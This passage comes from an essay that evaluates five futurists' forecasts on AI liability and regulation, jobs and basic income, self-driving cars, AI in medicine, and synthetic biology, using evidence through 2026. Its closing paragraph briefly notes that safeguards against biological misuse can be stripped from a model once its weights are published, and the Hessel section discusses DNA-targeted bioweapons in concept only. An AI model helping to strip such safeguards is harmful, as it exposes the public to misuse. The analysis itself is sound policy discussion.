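Jacobstein admitted there were "all kinds of problems" with his formula. He claimed only that people cannot expect ethical AI if they behave badly themselves, and he doubted that any simple set of rules would make an AI moral for ever. Russell and colleagues shared his doubt about rules. They thought turning a whole body of law into a goal for an AI was far beyond current methods, and would work badly anyway, because the law relies on people to interpret it sensibly.

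Since an AI has no legal standing, Jacobstein wanted its owners and users to be responsible for what it does, as a company is responsible for its employees. Critics can object that liability applies only after the harm is done. A company that causes a trillion dollars of damage cannot pay for it, and no court can compensate the victims of a catastrophe large enough to destroy the courts. Liability can also discourage useful products. Russell and colleagues imagined self-driving cars halving the roughly 40,000 annual deaths on American roads, and the makers facing 20,000 lawsuits instead of being thanked.

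The best argument for liability is that a company that expects to pay for accidents will spend money to prevent them. That works for harms the company could afford to pay for. Liability also leaves open how to divide the blame when one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third uses it.

Jacobstein said regulation "wouldn't be my first or second choice" because it moves slowly and lawyers who are not technologists tend to write it. But he also said that self-regulation would not be enough and that governments should enforce existing rules on accountability. His approach depends on the law more than his ranking suggests, because twelve layers of control cost money, and a company that installs them may lose business to one that does not, unless both have to.

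In his defence, a badly informed rule can do damage. If a law required a formal proof of safety for every AI, nobody could supply one for a chatbot. If it named particular tests, companies might train their models to pass those tests. But these are reasons to hire technologists as regulators. Jacobstein's own guidelines had suggested that later versions could become the basis of a legally enforceable framework, with certified laboratories and random inspections. Such rules could make companies prove that their safeguards work without telling them which ones to use.

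### Jobs and basic income

When workers moved from farms to factories, and later from factories to offices, new jobs replaced the old ones. In his current talks, Jacobstein argues that this time may be different because AI affects both manual and office work. He expects millions of new jobs but thinks the real issue is the ratio of new jobs to those that machine learning displaces.

The ratio of jobs created to jobs removed is the right thing to measure. If AI creates four million jobs and removes ten million, the promise of "millions of new jobs" comes true, but six million fewer people have work. The agency's description gives no ratio or date, so nobody can check the forecast.

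In the mid-2010s, Jacobstein predicted that basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, would be mainstream in progressive countries within five to ten years. Swiss voters rejected a basic income by more than three to one in June 2016. Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018, then let the trial end. By December 2026, no large, rich country paid every adult a basic income.

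Jacobstein was wrong if "mainstream" meant national policy. He was closer if he meant only that governments would take basic income seriously enough to run trials, but that was much easier to predict, since Russell and colleagues had already listed it as a research topic in 2015. His agency's description is more cautious and lists both the merits of basic income and its "potential incentive pitfalls" as topics for discussion, the latter presumably meaning that people would work less.

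## Four other teachers on AI in cars, work, medicine and biology

Brad Templeton, Vivek Wadhwa, Daniel Kraft and Andrew Hessel each discussed AI mainly within one field, and none is known for a general scheme for controlling AI, as Jacobstein is. Templeton's and Wadhwa's forecasts are the easiest to check, because there are good counts of car crashes and jobs.

### Templeton on self-driving cars

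Templeton believed that self-driving cars, which he called robocars, would save so many lives that delaying them was dangerous. In *When can this happen?*, written around 2008, he expected computing power to grow 256-fold by 2020, but warned that progress in algorithms was much harder to predict. He called 2020 "a possible time" for robocars if a leader such as the US president made them a national goal, as Kennedy had done with the Moon landing.

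No president did, but Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, so Templeton's date was right for a first service. His next forecast was too optimistic. According to RNZ's *Are you ready for self-driving cars?* (2016), he thought cars, taxis, buses and trucks were "a few years" from driving themselves. Ten years later, Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, but only in certain cities.

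He argued for developing robocars quickly in *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* (Templeton, 2018), after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. His figures imply that American drivers kill about one person every 80 million miles. He imagined a robocar 80 times worse, which would kill 100 people in 100 million miles of testing. If that testing led to cars that kill one person every 500 million miles, they would kill 2,000 people a year once they drove a trillion miles a year, while human drivers would kill 12,500 over the same distance. Each year of delay would then mean 10,500 more deaths, far more than the testing caused.

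The calculation holds only if testing on public roads brings the safe car sooner. Templeton saw that a bad crash could delay it by turning the public against the technology, so he recommended "aggressive development with reasonable prudence". He thought Uber had been too careless and Waymo probably too cautious. Uber sold its self-driving business in 2020. General Motors closed its robotaxi company, Cruise, in December 2024, after a crash that led to a settlement of roughly $10 million and a fine from California regulators, who found that Cruise had been less than truthful, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026). Waymo is still carrying passengers, so its caution now looks wiser than Templeton thought.

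He had less patience with the "trolley problem", the question of whom a car should hit if it can't avoid hitting somebody. When President Obama raised it in an interview, Templeton replied in *Yikes* (2016) that it did not deserve a president's attention. He had never read of a serious crash in which the driver couldn't avoid hitting somebody but could choose whom to hit. To make such choices, a car would also need abilities that ordinary driving does not require, such as counting the people in other cars or telling a child from a short adult.

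Templeton supposed that one such dilemma might arise for every 1,000 or 10,000 road deaths. If a perfect answer saved one extra life each time, it would save at most ten people per 10,000 deaths, while robocars that halve the number of deaths would save 5,000. It makes no sense to hold back the cars until philosophers agree. He would leave the question to "car 2.0" and have the first cars stay in their lane and obey the law. Davnall (2019) reached a similar answer from the physics of tyres and brakes in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, concluding that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving.

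Templeton was less convincing when he said that total brake failure would "never" happen to a robocar because it would have two braking systems and test them constantly. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith had already written that "systems fail" in *Driving at Perfection* (2012), objecting to this kind of confidence among people close to Google's car project, which later became Waymo.

Templeton expected cars to carry maps of every known construction zone, and the first car to find an unlisted one to warn the rest. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported that three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame, California, on 5 November 2026. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November,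 and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its cities. It had done the same in May after similar incidents, but its fixes had not worked. Waymo said the latest incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

Despite these failures, Waymo's overall record is not bad. *Designing a metric to measure robocar safety* (Templeton, 2018) proposes judging robocars by insurance cost per mile, which is about 6 cents for American drivers. This measure puts dented bumpers and deaths on a single scale. However, it leaves out costs that insurers don't pay, such as traffic jams, and makes a company look too safe if it hasn't yet driven far enough to have a rare fatal crash.

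*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of insurance claims that is close to Templeton's measure. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, published an independent study of crashes, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, in July 2026. Waymo has also published its own figures.

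| Comparison with human drivers | Waymo miles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | 88% fewer for property damage, 92% fewer for injury |
| IIHS | 50 million | 68% fewer crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Waymo | 270 million | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse |

All three point the same way, although Lewinsky, in *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*, noted that Austin was an exception in the IIHS data. Deaths are harder to judge because, at Templeton's rate for human drivers, 270 million miles would produce only three or four, too few for a reliable comparison. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software also keeps changing, so older results may not apply to the current cars. He thought robotaxis would have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to spread.

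Templeton is still strict about evidence. In a January 2026 Forbes column, reproduced in *Self-driving expert on statistics for Waymo, Tesla*, he warned that people who see a car make 200 perfect drives think it is almost ready, when it may be 1% of the way there. He has written much less about the dangers of advanced AI in general. The closest he came in his early essay was a list of "nightmare" events that could keep robocars off the road for decades, including a computer break-in that hurt large numbers of people.

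### Wadhwa on work

Wadhwa expected AI and robots to make people rich and leave most of them without jobs. In a Washington Post column, *We're heading into a jobless future, no matter what the government does*, Wadhwa (2014) predicted almost unlimited energy, food and clean water within two decades, with far fewer people doing the work. The following year, in *What we'll encounter on the path to the jobless future*, Wadhwa and Fertik predicted that the jobless future would arrive at about the same time. They accepted that machines had been replacing workers since the start of the industrial age, but thought machines had never done so this quickly or on this scale.

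That puts the deadline at about 2035. In another column, Wadhwa predicted a burst of new work before then, as people built factories, programmed robots, installed solar panels and fitted existing cars with self-driving equipment. He called the long term "uncertain for all", which is a much weaker claim than "jobless".

Wadhwa wanted "a new version of capitalism that benefits all", but the columns don't make clear what it would look like. He was more definite about what would not work. His list of his columns includes one from June 2017 headed "Why Universal Basic Income and tax breaks won't save us from the jobless future". Jacobstein, by contrast, had expected basic income to become mainstream.

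In *The Driver in the Driverless Car* (2017), Wadhwa and Alex Salkever proposed three questions for judging any technology: whether it can benefit everyone equally, what its risks and rewards are, and whether it makes people more autonomous or more dependent. The answers can be hard to weigh against each other, since a driverless taxi gives a blind passenger more independence but takes away a taxi driver's living. Almost nothing benefits everyone equally, so applying the first question strictly would rule out nearly every invention. The questions help readers notice who loses, but they don't settle how much a loss should count.

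When Wadhwa wrote about AI's dangers, he mostly meant unemployment and inequality, not machines that escape control. His view of work seems to have changed little between 2014 and 2017. In May 2017 he published a piece with a headline about whether AI was "the end of jobs or a new beginning", but the column on basic income followed nine days later.

By late 2026, companies had blamed AI for surprisingly few layoffs. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, whereas US employers laid off 1.6 million people in total in September 2026. The monthly figure has also been falling. A separate count, by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, fell from a record 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October.

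These counts miss companies that stop hiring. Goldman tries to include them in its model, and in June it estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries. The bank also estimated that construction work tied to data centers was 319,000 jobs above its normal trend. Wadhwa had predicted this sort of temporary boom, though he had factories in mind. The work ends when the buildings are finished. Total payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, although forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000.

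None of this suggests that the country is heading for joblessness, but the effect may not show up in a healthy economy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reported Goldman's finding that automation removes jobs mostly during recessions. The share of Americans in routine work, such as clerks and machine operators, fell during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and never recovered. A recession before 2035 would therefore test Wadhwa's forecast much better than 2026 has. Even so, Goldman expects AI to displace at most 9% of workers, which would be painful for millions of people but would leave most workers employed.

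Wadhwa's critics also doubt that doing a task is the same as doing a job. The political scientist Victor Menaldo argued in *The AI apocalypse that isnt coming* (Menaldo, 2026) that AI can increasingly perform an office worker's tasks but cannot vouch for the result. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, likewise expects people to spend more time checking and supervising. That would protect jobs only as long as checking takes many people, because if one person can check the work that ten used to do, the other nine could still lose their jobs.

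### Kraft on medicine

At his conference, first called FutureMed and later Exponential Medicine, Kraft presented AI to doctors mainly as something that would assist them. He wanted medicine to monitor people's health continuously instead of treating them occasionally, once they are ill. Wearable sensors and genetic tests produce more data than any doctor can read, so software has to sort it and show the doctor what matters. He said little about the dangers of AI outside medicine.

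The US Food and Drug Administration has authorized more than 1,000 health-related AI tools, and more than two in three American physicians use AI to some degree, according to an essay in TIME. This wide use does not show that patients do better.

The Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening is much better evidence. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read each scan as usual. In the other, an AI program first scored each scan for risk. One radiologist then read most of the scans and two read the riskiest ones, with the program's marks to guide them. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, according to results published in 2025. False alarms were about equally common, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI.

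Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more of them does not necessarily save lives. The researchers therefore also counted cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often the dangerous ones that a scan has missed. In January 2026 they reported 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference was small enough to be chance, but it shows that the lighter workload in the AI group did not lead to more missed cancers.

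This result strongly supports Kraft, since radiologists still made the decisions. It also shows why "assist or replace" is a misleading choice. The program replaced no individual radiologist, but a clinic that needs 44% fewer readings may eventually hire fewer radiologists.

A harder problem for Kraft is that doctors sometimes make the AI's answers worse. Jonathan Chen, a physician and AI researcher at Stanford, discussed this finding in The Future of Medicine's *Jonathan Chen on AI in Medicine*. In a 2024 experiment he worked on, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors may have gained so little from GPT-4 because they did not know when to take its advice.

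In *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, the investor Vinod Khosla and his co-author reject the medical societies' position that doctors must always have the final say. The essay discloses that Khosla has a financial interest in the argument, having invested in a company whose doctors supervise AI assistants.

The written cases also made the task easier for GPT-4, because somebody had already examined the patient and chosen what to write down. In The New York Times' *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* (2026), Dr. Schwamm, a stroke specialist, explained that a patient who complains of a "dead" arm may mean it is numb or weak. He finds out by examining the arm, sometimes with a pin. A chatbot that has only the patient's word "dead" may start from the wrong symptom. For now, Kraft's position is well supported for screening and for patients whom somebody has to examine, but much less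 so for diagnosis from a written record.

### Hessel on biology

Hessel describes living cells as computers and DNA as the software they run. On this view, a biologist can write new genetic instructions on a screen, order the DNA and put it into a cell. He hoped this would make personal medicines cheap, including viruses that attack one patient's cancer.

He also saw that people could use the same skills to do harm. In November 2012 he published *Hacking the President's DNA* with Steven Kotler and Marc Goodman, who chaired the university's policy, law and ethics track (Hessel, 2012). They wrote that the US government was secretly collecting the DNA of world leaders and reportedly protecting President Obama's. Someone who decoded a leader's DNA might find embarrassing information in it. They warned that in the "not-too-distant future" an attacker might use the DNA to design a biological weapon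 aimed at that one person.

The authors suggested a surprising defence, "radical transparency", which a blog post on the article in *The Atlantic* quotes with approval. The government could release the president's DNA, perhaps only to researchers with security clearance, so that many people could look for weaknesses and prepare protection. Programmers often make the same case for publishing their code, but they can fix the flaws that others find. Because a president cannot change his DNA, publication would help attackers at once, while the defenders might need years to develop a treatment. Releasing the DNA only to a small cleared group would hardly be radical transparency, but it is much easier to defend.

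No attack of this kind is publicly known, perhaps partly because biology is less like software than Hessel's comparison suggests. A program usually does the same thing each time it runs, while a living thing varies, evolves and reacts to its surroundings in ways nobody fully understands. An attacker who can buy DNA cheaply still needs the practical skill to make it do what he wants, just as cheap computing was not enough to produce a safe driverless car.

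AI could weaken that protection by supplying some of the missing knowledge, but this was not Hessel's main warning. *The Genesis Machine*, the 2022 book on synthetic biology he wrote with the futurist Amy Webb, treats misuse as a serious risk of biology itself and describes AI chiefly as a tool that helps scientists design and understand living things. The book came out nine months before ChatGPT, when few people outside the field had used a chatbot that could answer technical questions.

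By 2026, developers of leading models were treating biological misuse as a risk of AI. Some put safeguards on their public models to refuse dangerous requests, and let biomedical organisations apply for versions with fewer restrictions. This is closer to Hessel's option of sharing with a cleared group than to his option of telling everyone. But a filter that blocks a would-be attacker can also block a student or a small laboratory working on a vaccine. The approach also depends on the developer keeping the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, private. Once a company publishes them, anyone with enough skill can try to remove the safeguards, and the company cannot take the model back.
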